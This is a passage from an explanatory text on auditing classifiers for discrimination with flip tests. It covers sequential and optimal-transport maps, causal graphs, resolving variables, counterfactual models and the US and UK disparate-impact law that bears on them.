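Suppose the features are years of experience and a test score, in that order. A woman has 8 years of experience and a score of 60. The auditor finds her counterpart in three steps.

1. Find her rank in experience among all women, say 70%, and take the value at that rank among all men, say 13 years.
2. Find her rank in test scores among women who also have about 8 years of experience, say 40%.
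3. Take the score at the 40% rank among men with about 13 years of experience, say 66.

Her counterpart has 13 years of experience and a score of 66. If there were a third feature, the auditor would rank her on it among women who share her experience and score, then find the value at that rank among men with 13 years of experience and a score of 66.

Let $F_{s,1}$ be the distribution function of the first feature in group $s$, and let $F_{s,2}(\cdot \mid v)$ be that of the second feature among members of group $s$ whose first feature equals $v$. The map is

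$$T_1(x_1) = F_{1,1}^{-1}\big(F_{0,1}(x_1)\big), \qquad T_2(x_1, x_2) = F_{1,2}^{-1}\big(F_{0,2}(x_2 \mid x_1) \,\big|\, T_1(x_1)\big).$$

The men used in step 3 must have the counterpart's 13 years of experience, not the woman's 8. Step 1 gives the moved women the men's distribution of experience, and step 3 gives them the men's distribution of scores at each level of experience. Together, the two steps reproduce the men's joint distribution of experience and scores, so the result is an exact transport map as long as there are no ties.

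As with a single feature, the auditor doesn't need to choose a distance or justify the units. In this kind of map, each of the counterpart's values depends only on the person's values on that feature and the earlier ones, and never falls when the person's value on that feature rises. De Lara and Ganassali restate Rosenblatt's result that, for groups with densities, there is only one such map for each order of the features.

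They also show that, unlike the optimal-transport map, it stays consistent across three or more groups. In the earlier example of three groups, if we match on experience first, the woman at $(1, 0)$ in group A maps to $(1, 0.6)$ in group C, whether we map her directly or through group B.

### A report on one person

The auditor can explain the woman's counterpart with one sentence per feature:

- "You have more experience than 70% of women, and the man in the same position among men has 13 years."
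- "Your score is higher than those of 40% of women with about your experience, and the man in the same position among men with about 13 years scores 66."

She can check the first sentence by counting, but to check the second she also needs to know which women the auditor included as having "about" 8 years of experience. The 40% compares her only with those women, so it can differ from her percentile among all women. If women with more experience tend to score higher, a score of 60 might be higher than the scores of 55% of all women but only 40% of women with her experience.

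### The order changes who flips

In the earlier example, experience $x_1$ and test score $x_2$ are unrelated among women and have a correlation of 0.6 among men. Men with experience $x_1$ have scores that average $0.6x_1$ with a standard deviation of 0.8. Matching experience first therefore gives

$$T(x_1, x_2) = (x_1,\; 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2),$$

and matching scores first gives

$$T(x_1, x_2) = (0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2,\; x_2).$$

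The table compares these maps for the model that accepts everyone with $x_2 > 0$.

| Map | Counterpart of the woman at $(1, -0.5)$ | Gross flips |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | $(1, 0.2)$ | 20.5% |
| Optimal transport | $(0.791, -0.158)$ | 10.2% |
| Score first | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | 0% |

All three maps reproduce the men's distribution exactly and give zero net flips, so the two groups' records are not enough to determine which map is right.

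When scores come first, nobody flips, because the model uses only scores and the test reduces to a one-feature flip test. Whenever a model applies a single cut-off to one feature, putting that feature first produces the fewest possible flips. An auditor who wanted to protect the model could therefore choose an order that produces few flips, and eight features can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

When the model uses both features, the matching order can change which people are flipped without changing how many. For the model that accepts $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, gross flips are 6.4% under either order, compared with 5.3% under the optimal-transport map. For example, the model rejects a woman at $(1.5, 0.2)$. If experience is matched first, her counterpart is at $(1.5, 1.06)$ and the model accepts him. If scores are matched first, he is at $(1.32, 0.2)$ and the model rejects him too.

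Which feature to match first depends on why experience and test scores are correlated among men, and two explanations fit the same data. If people do better on the test because of what they learn at work, a woman with a man's career would also have the score that goes with it, so experience should come first. If employers hire and keep people who do well on such tests, scores should come first.

### Very unequal weights on the features

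The sequential map is also an extreme case of optimal transport. Carlier, Galichon and Santambrogio (2008), in *From Knothe's transport to Brenier's map*, gave each feature its own weight in the cost:

$$c(x, y) = \lambda_1 (x_1 - y_1)^2 + \lambda_2 (x_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + \lambda_d (x_d - y_d)^2.$$

They proved that if each weight becomes negligible compared with the one before it, the optimal-transport map approaches the sequential map that starts with feature 1. When $\lambda_1$ dominates, the best map must minimize the transport cost of the first feature, which means matching people by rank on that feature. Among the maps that do this, the best one minimizes the cost of the second feature, which means matching people who share the same value of the first feature by their rank on the second. The same argument applies to each later feature.

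For two normal groups, Carlier and colleagues give the map explicitly. In the example with correlation 0.6, if experience has weight $w$ and scores have weight 1, it is

$$T(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{w^2 + 1.6w + 1}} \begin{pmatrix} w + 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.6w & 1 + 0.8w \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary optimal-transport map. As $w$ grows, it approaches the map that matches experience first, and as $w$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the map that matches scores first. Multiplying all experience values by 2 has the same effect as setting $w = 4$, which is why changing the units changed the flips earlier. An auditor who picks an order is therefore making the most extreme choice of units. *From Knothe's Rearrangement to Brenier's Optimal Transport Map* (Bonnotte, 2012) showed that the path from the sequential map to the optimal-transport map is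 smooth for smooth distributions on a space without edges.

The theorem can fail when group 1 has ties. In a counterexample by Carlier and colleagues, group 0 fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square that runs from −1 to 1 on both features, and group 1 lies along the line $x_2 = 0$. The optimal-transport map keeps $x_1$ unchanged and sets $x_2$ to 0, however heavily the cost weights $x_2$, so a person at $(-0.3, 0.5)$ goes to $(-0.3, 0)$.

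The sequential map that starts with $x_2$ ranks her by $x_1$ among people with $x_2 = 0.5$, whose values of $x_1$ run from −1 to 0. Her rank is 70%, so the map sends her to $(0.4, 0)$. If a model accepts people with $x_1 > 0$, its decision flips under this map but not under the other.

Using very unequal weights is a convenient way to compute the sequential map with ordinary transport software. De Lara and Ganassali did this for two groups of 49 points, with one weight a trillion times the other. The shortcut is unsafe, however, when the first feature is a yes/no answer or a count.

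### Letting a causal graph set the order

An auditor can justify an order for matching features by drawing a causal graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. A feature's parents are the features with arrows pointing to it. The auditor matches each feature after its parents, ranking people on it only among those with similar values on the parents. In a graph for German credit records that Fernandes Machado and colleagues use, the seventh feature has four parents among the six features before it, so the auditor can ignore the other two when matching it.

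Plečko and Meinshausen developed this approach to repair data before training a classifier. Their R package, fairadapt, works through the graph one feature at a time, replacing the values of one group's members with those they would have had in the other group. If education is a cause of salary, for example, the package ranks a woman's salary among women with her education, then finds the salary at that rank among men with the education she would have had as a man.

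Few women have exactly the same parent values, so the method estimates each rank with quantile regression forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts people into small groups by their features. For a given woman, the forest weights every other person by how often the trees put the two in the same group. The method uses this weighted sample to approximate people like her and estimates her rank within it.

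Plečko and Meinshausen report results for five 30-year-old non-white men in the COMPAS data, which contain records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. When moved to the white distribution, a man with 17 prior offences and no juvenile record is assigned 13 prior offences. A man with 20 prior offences and two juvenile felonies is assigned only 11, and no juvenile felonies. The order of the two men reverses, probably because 20 prior offences are less unusual among people with juvenile felonies. Each man's new number of prior offences still depends on his rank, but he is ranked among people with a similar juvenile record.

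They tested the repair on census income records and on COMPAS, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test data 20 times. On the census data, no competing method beat theirs on both accuracy and the parity gap. On COMPAS, only a method that reweights the training data did slightly better. These results show the moved data are useful for training fair classifiers, but the experiments didn't test whether any individual's new values are right.

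The census data also contradicted the graph, which had no arrow from sex to age or race. Women in the records were more likely than men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be black. Plečko and Meinshausen attributed this to how the data had been sampled. They kept only white people and matched the ages of men and women, which left 26,052 of the 48,842 records. An auditor can compare groups in the same way to find some mistakes in a proposed graph before running the test.

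### Accepting some group differences as legitimate

A graph also lets the auditor hold a feature fixed if the protected attribute influences it in a way the auditor considers legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the term "resolving variable" for such a feature in 2017. For example, women who applied to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s often chose departments with low admission rates. If everyone was free to choose, an auditor might treat department as resolving. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that the same feature can be resolving in one setting and not in another. An employer hiring for a physical job might treat strength as resolving, while an athletics programme that doesn't want to favour men for their strength would not.

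To build a counterpart, the auditor keeps the person's own value on a resolving variable and matches the remaining features given that value. Suppose women average one standard deviation less experience than men, and their scores average 0.2 lower than those of men with the same experience. Suppose also that each extra unit of experience raises scores by 0.6 in both groups. Scores then average −0.8 among women and 0 among men, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A model that accepts people with scores above 0 accepts 21.2% of women and 50% of men.

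| Treatment of experience | Change in a woman's score | Net flips |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | +0.8 | −28.8% |
| Resolving | +0.2 | −6.2% |

When experience is treated as a resolving variable, the test finds only the women who would pass if they scored as well as men with the same experience. The other 22.6 points of the gap come through experience, whose influence the auditor has accepted. Net flips no longer equal the demographic parity gap, so a report should give both figures and name the resolving variables.

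Making one feature resolving can also hold others fixed. In a simulation by Plečko and Meinshausen, the protected attribute influenced a third feature only through the second. Making both the second and third features resolving gave nearly the same result as making only the second resolving.

They also warn against adapting the features alone. Suppose group membership influences both $R$ and $X$, but only $X$ affects the outcome. If an analyst treats $R$ as resolving, removes the group difference from $X$ and trains on the original outcomes, the classifier gives weight to $R$ because $R$ still reveals the group. They therefore adapt the outcomes as well. A flip test can miss a similar problem. If the audited model uses a resolving variable as a proxy for the group, each person and their counterpart have the same value of that variable, so its use causes no flips.

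Sometimes only part of a difference between groups seems legitimate. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest adjusting convictions for policing alone if heavier policing explains some of black defendants' extra convictions. The counterpart then has the amount of policing that someone of the same rank in the other group experiences, while any other influence of race on convictions remains. This requires data on policing, which many criminal records lack.

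### Testing sequential transport

Fernandes Machado and colleagues use the same recursion but describe it as optimal transport on one feature at a time. Their algorithm sorts the features so that parents come first. For each feature, it uses a Gaussian kernel to give more weight to people in group 0 whose parent values are close to those of the person being matched, and to people in group 1 whose parent values are close to those of her counterpart. It then estimates the feature's distribution in each group and matches by rank.

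In an artificial example, a scoring model gave 18.24% to a member of group 0 at $(-2, -1)$. That member's counterpart scored 61.40% if $x_1$ influences $x_2$, 56.34% if $x_2$ influences $x_1$, and 56.5% under the optimal-transport map. The change in score was also divided into steps, measured in percentage points.

| Step | $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | $x_2$ influences $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change the group only | −10.66 | −10.66 |
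| Change $x_1$ | +15.63 | +34.24 |
| Change $x_2$ | +38.18 | +14.51 |
| Total | +43.15 | +38.09 |

The steps fit the scoring formula only if belonging to group 1 lowers the score, but the printed formula adds the group term. The larger share goes to whichever feature changes last, partly because that change moves the score through the region near 50%, where the scoring curve is steepest. The steps are easy to read, but they don't measure how much the model relies on each feature.

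Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tested what happens when the graph is wrong. In a sample of 500 where the two features were independent within each group, they added a false arrow between the features, first in one direction and then in the other. The counterparts barely changed. This was an easy test, because ranking people among those with a similar $x_1$ makes little difference when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent. In the example with correlation 0.6, reversing the arrow changed gross flips from 20.5% to zero.

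They then compared three methods on real data. The table shows the average change in a model's predicted probability after replacing the protected group's features with those of their counterparts. None of these models takes the protected attribute as an input.

| Data and prediction | Quantile forests | Optimal transport | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, above-median first-year grade | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
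| Census, income above $50,000 | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.25 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

The paper's appendix gives 0.20 instead of 0.18 for sequential transport on the law school data. The three methods agree there, but all exact transport maps give the same average, as in the earlier law school audit. Their agreement therefore suggests that all three reproduced the white applicants' distribution reasonably well, but it gives little information about individual counterparts.

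By the same reasoning, at least two of the three methods missed the target on each of the other datasets. This may be partly because the graph-based methods are not always designed to reach it. Fairadapt, for example, leaves a feature unchanged if the graph doesn't place it downstream of the protected attribute, even when the groups differ on it.

The differences between these methods are large enough to reverse an audit's conclusion. The version of the COMPAS model that uses race predicted that 23% of the non-white defendants who did not reoffend would do so. For their white counterparts, the figure was 18% with optimal transport, 22% with quantile forests and 41% with sequential transport. The model therefore seems to disfavour non-white defendants under optimal transport but to strongly favour them under sequential transport.

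### Categories, thin data and wrong arrows

How categories are handled may explain some of these differences. For a categorical feature, Fernandes Machado and colleagues fitted a model in group 1 that predicts the category from its parents. They then drew each counterpart's category at random from the predicted probabilities, without using the person's own category. If half of each group has a degree and nothing else predicts it, half of the people get a counterpart whose degree status differs from theirs, even though the groups are identical. A model that accepts only people with degrees would then flip half the group. The random splitting that Plečko and Meinshausen use would leave everyone's degree status unchanged in this case.

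Any random draw also affects the features that come later. If a woman without a degree draws a counterpart with one, her salary is then matched among men with degrees.

Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) avoid the random draws in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*. They transport the predicted probabilities, as in the method described earlier, and then assign categories so that the totals match group 1. They still compute these probabilities without using the person's own category.

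Conditional ranks also need a lot of data. Suppose each group has 1,000 people with independent, normally distributed features, and "similar" means within 0.1 standard deviations. For a woman who is average on everything, about 80 members of each group are similar on one feature, about 6 on two, and probably nobody on three. The faster version of the algorithm by Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic stores the distributions on a grid, which also grows quickly with the number of parents. With 15 grid points per feature, a feature with three parents needs about 51,000 cells and one with six needs about 171 million. They therefore offer another version that uses distance-based weights instead.

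Including less similar people gives larger samples but weakens the relationship between features. In the example with correlation 0.6, if the auditor matches experience first and uses a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5, the counterparts' correlation is 0.49 even with unlimited data. For the model that accepts $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, net flips are −4.2% instead of −5.3%.

Errors also pass down the chain. With experience first, a counterpart whose estimated experience is 0.2 too high gets a score that is 0.12 too high, plus any error in estimating the score itself. Errors have more steps to build up in a long chain, so the last features are usually the least reliable. An auditor can place features with many parents near the end only if the graph allows it.

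Some mistakes in the graph are easier to detect than others. If the auditor leaves out an arrow between two related features, the counterparts lose that relationship. In the example with correlation 0.6, leaving out the only arrow gives the two separate quantile maps that missed the whole parity gap earlier. The auditor can detect this mistake by comparing net flips with the parity gap. An unnecessary arrow does little harm, except that it leaves less data for each estimate.

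If the arrow points the wrong way, the moved group still has exactly the same distribution as group 1. Comparing the counterparts with group 1 therefore can't reveal the mistake, even though the mistake can change who flips. The auditor needs outside evidence about the direction, such as which feature was fixed earlier in life. Without it, the auditor can run the test under every defensible direction and see which people flip in all of them.

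## What a flip shows about discrimination, and what it does not

Suppose a hiring model rejects a woman with 8 years of experience and a test score of 60, but accepts her counterpart, a man with 14 years and a score of 75. An auditor could make three claims about this flip. The statistical claim is that the model treats her worse than a man in a corresponding position. The causal claim is that the model would have accepted her had she been a man. The legal claim is that the employer unlawfully discriminated against her. Each needs different evidence, and the legal claim does not always depend on the causal one.

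Anyone with both groups' records, the map and access to the model can check the statistical claim, which holds regardless of why men's and women's careers differ. Black and colleagues claim only this. They look for patterns that may indicate discrimination, and they do not regard everyone in a flipset as a victim, since the employer may have a good reason for the difference. They treat a flipset as a starting point for investigation with slower methods that look inside the model. But the question that motivates their test, whether the model would have treated someone differently had they belonged to another group, is causal, so readers of an audit can easily take a flip as the answer.

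### The causal model behind "had she been a man"

To evaluate the causal claim, we need a structural causal model, in which each feature follows an equation:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{causes of } X_i,\; U_i).$$

The noise term $U_i$ stands for everything else about a person that affects the feature. As an example, let $S$ be 0 for women and 1 for men, and suppose that years of experience $X_1$ and test score $X_2$ follow

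$$X_1 = 5 + 6S + U_1, \qquad X_2 = 50 + 2X_1 + 3S + U_2.$$

The woman's counterfactual takes three steps.

1. Solve for her noise terms. Her 8 years of experience give $U_1 = 8 - 5 = 3$, and her score of 60 gives $U_2 = 60 - 50 - 16 = -6$.
2. Set $S$ to 1 and keep her noise terms.
3. Recompute her features. She would have $5 + 6 + 3 = 14$ years of experience and a score of $50 + 28 + 3 - 6 = 75$.

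Let $g_0(u)$ be the features that the equations produce from noise terms $u$ when $S$ is 0, and $g_1(u)$ the features they produce when $S$ is 1. The three steps then amount to the counterfactual map

$$C(x) = g_1\big(g_0^{-1}(x)\big).$$

Each person has a single counterfactual only if different noise terms always produce different features. A yes/no feature usually breaks this condition, so a person has several possible counterfactuals, each with a probability.

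A flip test can answer the causal question only if the counterfactual map is a transport map, so that the women, had they been men, would have had the same distribution of features as the actual men. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* proves that this holds if $S$ is exogenous, meaning that no feature influences $S$ and that $S$ shares no hidden causes with the features.

A medical example from De Lara and Ganassali shows what can go wrong otherwise. A gene affects both whether people smoke and how healthy they are. For illustration, let the gene's activity be $X_1 = U_1$, let a person smoke if $X_1 + U_A > 0$, and let their health score be $X_2 = X_1 - A + U_2$, where $A$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for others and all the noise terms are standard normal. Smoking lowers a person's health score by 1 and does not change the gene's activity. But the gene's activity averages 1.13 higher in smokers,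 so their health scores average 0.13 higher than non-smokers'. Every transport map from non-smokers to smokers therefore raises the average health score, which makes smoking look slightly beneficial.

The features in a hiring or credit record rarely cause a person's sex or race, so exogeneity is plausible in many audits, although nobody can test it. It can still fail because of who is in the pool. If only unusually determined women apply to a firm known for hiring men, the male applicants do not show what these women would have been like as men.

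### When everyone shifts by the same amount

In the two-equation model, every woman's counterfactual has 6 more years of experience and 15 more points. Of the 15 points, 12 come from the extra experience and 3 directly from $S$. This is an example of the linear case described earlier, in which the optimal-transport map is also the counterfactual map. If the matrix $M$ holds the features' effects on one another and the vector $w$ holds the direct effects of $S$, the counterfactual map is the shift

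$$C(x) = x + (I - M)^{-1}w, \qquad \text{here} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sequential map gives the same shift in any order, and the choice of units makes no difference. The shift equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so the auditor doesn't need the equations.

A shift changes only the averages, so the auditor can rule this case out if men's scores are more spread out than women's, or if experience and scores are more strongly correlated among men. Researchers often fit models that assume a shift anyway. When *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* applied one to the law school data, with one equation for grades and one for test scores, some of the counterfactual students had grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. An estimated optimal-transport map produced counterfactuals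 closer to the real students but matched unusual students poorly. For typical students, the two methods gave similar results.

The optimal-transport map can also be the counterfactual map when the causal model isn't linear, for instance if changing group multiplies every feature by the same factor and then adds a constant. Nobody has yet worked out all the causal models for which the two maps agree.

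### What each map implies about causes

In other cases, interpreting flips causally requires accepting the causal assumptions that come with the map. De Lara and Ganassali worked out these assumptions for models in which each feature has its own independent noise term and each group's distribution has a density.

If the causal graph has no loops, the features can be ordered so that no feature's counterfactual value depends on a later feature. The optimal-transport map has a symmetric matrix of partial derivatives, so if one feature's counterpart value does not depend on a second feature, the second's counterpart value cannot depend on the first. In a loop-free model, the optimal-transport map is therefore the counterfactual map only if each feature's counterpart value is an increasing function of that feature alone.

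The two groups that differed only in correlation do not meet this condition. The optimal-transport map sent $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0.949x_1 + 0.316x_2,\; 0.316x_1 + 0.949x_2)$, so each new value mixes both old ones. No loop-free model with independent noise terms has this counterfactual map, but a model with a loop does. In that model, women's features are simply their noise terms, and men's features follow

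$$x_1 = 0.333x_2 + 0.843u_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.333x_1 + 0.843u_2.$$

An auditor who reads these flips causally must therefore believe, for example, that experience and test scores raise each other equally strongly, but only among men. A hidden factor that affects both features could also produce the map. Either explanation could be true, but few auditors who choose optimal transport have one of them in mind.

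With three or more groups, the optimal-transport maps may not fit any causal model, even one with loops. Under a causal model, a person keeps the same noise terms in every group, so mapping someone from group A to group C through group B gives the same result as mapping them directly. In the earlier three-group example, the optimal-transport maps gave the woman a different counterpart when she was mapped through B than when she was mapped directly.

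Sequential maps always fit some causal model. To construct such a model, let a person's first noise term be her rank on experience in her group, and let her second be her rank on test scores among members of her group with the same experience. The model's equations return the experience and test score at those ranks in group $S$. Setting $S$ to 1 while keeping the ranks reproduces the sequential map.

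This guarantee is weak because it holds for every order of the features. For the model that accepted everyone with $x_2 > 0$, matching on experience before scores flipped 20.5% of women, while matching on scores before experience flipped nobody. Each figure is the correct causal answer under some causal model that reproduces the data perfectly. Even with the correct causal graph, the sequential map can be wrong if a noise term that raises a feature in one group lowers it in the other.

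De Lara and Ganassali therefore warn against choosing a map on statistical intuition alone, and ask analysts to check that the map doesn't contradict their existing causal assumptions. De Lara also co-wrote *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, which makes the fullest case for optimal transport.

### The case for transport without a causal model

That case is mainly practical. A full causal model needs a graph, an equation for each variable and a distribution for the noise, and experts would have to agree on all of these for every new dataset. Algorithms can learn a graph from data, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the graph would still need equations. Equations of the wrong form can produce people who could not exist, as with the impossible grade averages.

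A transport map needs only the two groups' records, and its counterparts are realistic. Black and colleagues count this realism as a reason to trust the model's outputs for them. Their argument supports the statistical claim well but does little for the causal one, because a realistic counterpart can still differ from who the person would have been in the other group.

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* also appeals to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a counterfactual statement is true if it holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which its condition is met. Optimal transport likewise pairs people with similar counterparts. But Lewis's comparison concerns one statement at a time, while optimal transport minimizes the total difference between pairs across the whole group. It may therefore not match a woman with a man who closely resembles her if he is needed as somebody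 else's counterpart.

The legal argument is that countries such as the US and the UK recognize forms of discrimination that do not require a causal link to the protected attribute, so a causal test could miss them. For example, suppose that a region has few colleges, so people there are more likely to lack a certificate that an employer requires. They are also more likely to belong to an ethnic minority, but being in the minority does not cause anyone to lack the certificate. A causal test that accounts for region would find no effect of ethnicity, but a flip test would show that the requirement disadvantages the minority.

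### Why records cannot settle the causal claim

The assumption that people keep their rank cannot be tested. The same is true of causal models in general, because two of them can fit the same data and give different answers for the same person. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives a simple example. Let $U$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let $S$ be the group, 0 or 1. In one model, $X = S + U$. In the other, $X = U$ in group 0 and $X = 2 - U$ in group 1. Under both models, $X$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 1 to 2 in group 1.

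A member of group 0 with a value of 0.8 has a counterfactual value of 1.8 under the first model and 1.2 under the second. If a classifier accepts values above 1.5, she flips only under the first model.

Experiments do not remove the problem. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps on average, but if Alice took it and recovered, no trial can show whether she would have recovered without it. De Lara and Ganassali note that, for this reason, the statistician Philip Dawid concluded in 2000 that counterfactual reasoning is unscientific. An audit cannot even run such a trial, because nobody can assign people to a sex or race at random.

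Some causal claims hold under every model in which $S$ is exogenous. Every counterfactual map is then a transport map, so if the model accepts a share $a$ of women and a larger share $b$ of men, at least $b - a$ of all women would have been accepted only as men. Among rejected women, the share who would have been accepted as men is therefore at least

$$\frac{b - a}{1 - a},$$

and at most $b/(1-a)$, or 1 if that is smaller. Tian and Pearl derived bounds of this kind in 2000. In the earlier example where a model accepted 21.2% of women and 50% of men, between 37% and 63% of the rejected women would have been accepted had they been men. An auditor can report this range without choosing a map. The range does not identify the women, and a flipset that names them depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

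### The objection that sex is not a switch

In the causal model, sex is a variable that we can change while the person, represented by her noise terms, stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this model, arguing that many of the features a causal graph shows as effects of sex are part of what makes sex the social category it is. If so, we cannot change sex while leaving the rest of the mechanism alone. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a group, and a different kind of counterfactual, about how the group's social meaning would change if those features changed.

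Hair length shows the difficulty of defining a counterfactual. A causal model would have an arrow from sex to hair length and a noise term for each woman's own taste. But wearing short hair means something different for a woman than for a man, so it isn't clear what "the same taste" would be in a man. The same problem affects the woman who spent six years at home with children. If we remove those years to find her counterfactual, we assume that they resulted from her sex and not her own preferences, and we can't check that assumption with the model's equations.

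This objection is stronger than untestability, which would mean only that we cannot find the answer to "would she have been hired as a man?" If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the question may not have a definite answer.

One reply is to drop the causal claim and keep the statistical one. A transport map compares two existing populations, so using it doesn't require imagining a woman as a man. The auditor can also submit the counterpart's record to the model and observe the output. The only claim in doubt is that the woman's record would have matched her counterpart's if she had been a man.

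Another reply is to ask about perception instead. Researchers who send employers identical CVs under different names change only what the employer believes about the applicant's sex or race. The experiment is well defined, but it tests the all-else-equal comparison, so it cannot detect a model that uses hair length as a stand-in for sex.

Under either reply, the auditor must still decide which features to match. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that this decision depends partly on what we think is fair, because the facts about what sex causes are not enough to determine it. The auditor should therefore defend the list of matched features as a judgment about fairness.

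### Newer methods that state their causal assumptions

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues work out when data determine the counterfactuals of outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. They assume that the noise is independent of the causes and uniform over a cube with as many dimensions as the outcome, and that optimal transport maps this noise to each group's distribution. This is in effect the earlier rank matching with a cube as the reference, computed as a continuous flow that a neural network can learn.

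The data determine the answer because the assumptions rule out all other mechanisms. The main theorem also states that the counterfactual map preserves order in a sense that generalizes ranks on one feature. The appendix proves this for ordinary distances only under a further condition, for example that the derivative matrices of the maps to and from the cube commute. Without such a condition, two people can swap places on some combination of features.

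De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on points on ellipses, where the correct counterfactuals were known. Its average error was 0.8%, compared with 607% for an earlier method. They also generated chest X-rays of patients as if they had been of another race. A classifier detected the new race almost as reliably as it detects race in real images. The difference was 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for an earlier method. An auditor could use such pairs to flip-test a diagnostic model, but the team stresses that checks of this kind are not evidence of causal validity.

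*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* does not pair individuals. In its causal model, each student has an ability that is independent of group, and coursework depends on ability, group and chance. A student's counterfactual keeps her ability but redraws the chance part, so it is a distribution and not a single person. A predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in every group at each level of ability.

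An auditor could therefore look for a gap at each ability level. Suppose half of each group has high ability, and a model hires 80% of high-ability men and 20% of other men, but 20% of high-ability women and 80% of other women. It hires half of each group, so the overall gap is zero, but the gap is 60 percentage points at each level.

The method corrects a predictor by ranking each student's predicted grade among students with the same group and ability, then replacing that grade with the average of the groups' predictions at that rank. The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of records, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many records. The method's weak point is its assumption that ability can be computed exactly from the features and the group. If coursework understates women's ability and the formula does not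 correct for this, women and men with the same computed ability are not equally able.

The usual counterfactual changes a variable by overriding its equation. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, study backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation and ask what different background conditions would have produced the change. In their example, one stop signal halts two production lines. If someone had kept line A running despite the signal, line B would still have stopped. If the controls had worked as usual, line A could have been running only if the signal was off, so line B would have been running too.

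Many backgrounds may be possible, so Liu and colleagues use optimal transport to choose the one that changes the noise terms least. When sex has no causes in the model, this gives the usual answer to "had she been a man?", because the smallest change alters only sex. For questions about other features, such as "had she had 14 years of experience?", the answer differs from the usual one.

In the two-equation model, overriding the woman's experience raises her score by 12 points to 72. Backtracking can explain the new experience in two ways. If she is still a woman, her first noise term must rise from 3 to 9, a squared change of 36. If she is a man, only $S$ changes, from 0 to 1, a squared change of 1. The smallest change therefore makes her a man with a score of 75. If the auditor had coded men as 10 instead of 1, and scaled the equations to match, the squared change in $S$ would have been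 100 and she would have stayed a woman with a score of 72. As with transport between groups, the answer can depend on arbitrary units. Backtracking also needs a fully known causal model, and it was tested only on artificial models with up to ten variables.

### What discrimination law requires

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs without showing that either measured the ability to do the work.

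Congress put the rule into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. Under section 703(k), the person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact.

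Black and colleagues are therefore right that a disparate-impact claim does not require proof that sex or race caused the decision. But it does require proof that the employer's practice caused the disparity. The Supreme Court required such a causal link in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but held that a statistical imbalance alone is not enough.

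The federal government has since withdrawn much of its support for these claims. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. Only Congress can change section 703(k), so the order does not stop job applicants from suing under it. Rules on credit, housing and education have different legal bases, so auditors in those areas need to check the current regulations.

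Under section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone is unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU directives on race and sex discrimination use a similar test. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the directives require the other side to prove that there was none.

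The UK Supreme Court addressed causation in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the reason, but did have to show that the test caused the disadvantage, both to the group and to themselves. A candidate who failed because he did not prepare would not have a claim.

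### Where a flip test could serve as evidence

Net flips add nothing to the proof that a disparity exists, because a court can calculate the gap in acceptance rates directly, without a transport map that the other side could dispute.

Flipsets are more useful for finding the practice that causes a disparity. An auditor who sees that the disfavoured women mostly have short careers can query the model with that feature changed and present the results as evidence.

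A flip test can also find effects that offset one another, as in the hiring model that accepted 30% of women and 27% of men. An employer might cite those rates as a defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, but the employer then promoted a larger share of the black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final result did not excuse the test. That test was a separate hurdle, while the hiring model combines hair length and experience into one score, so *Teal* does not settle whether women could challenge the weight on experience by itself. Section 703(k) allows a whole decision process to count as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

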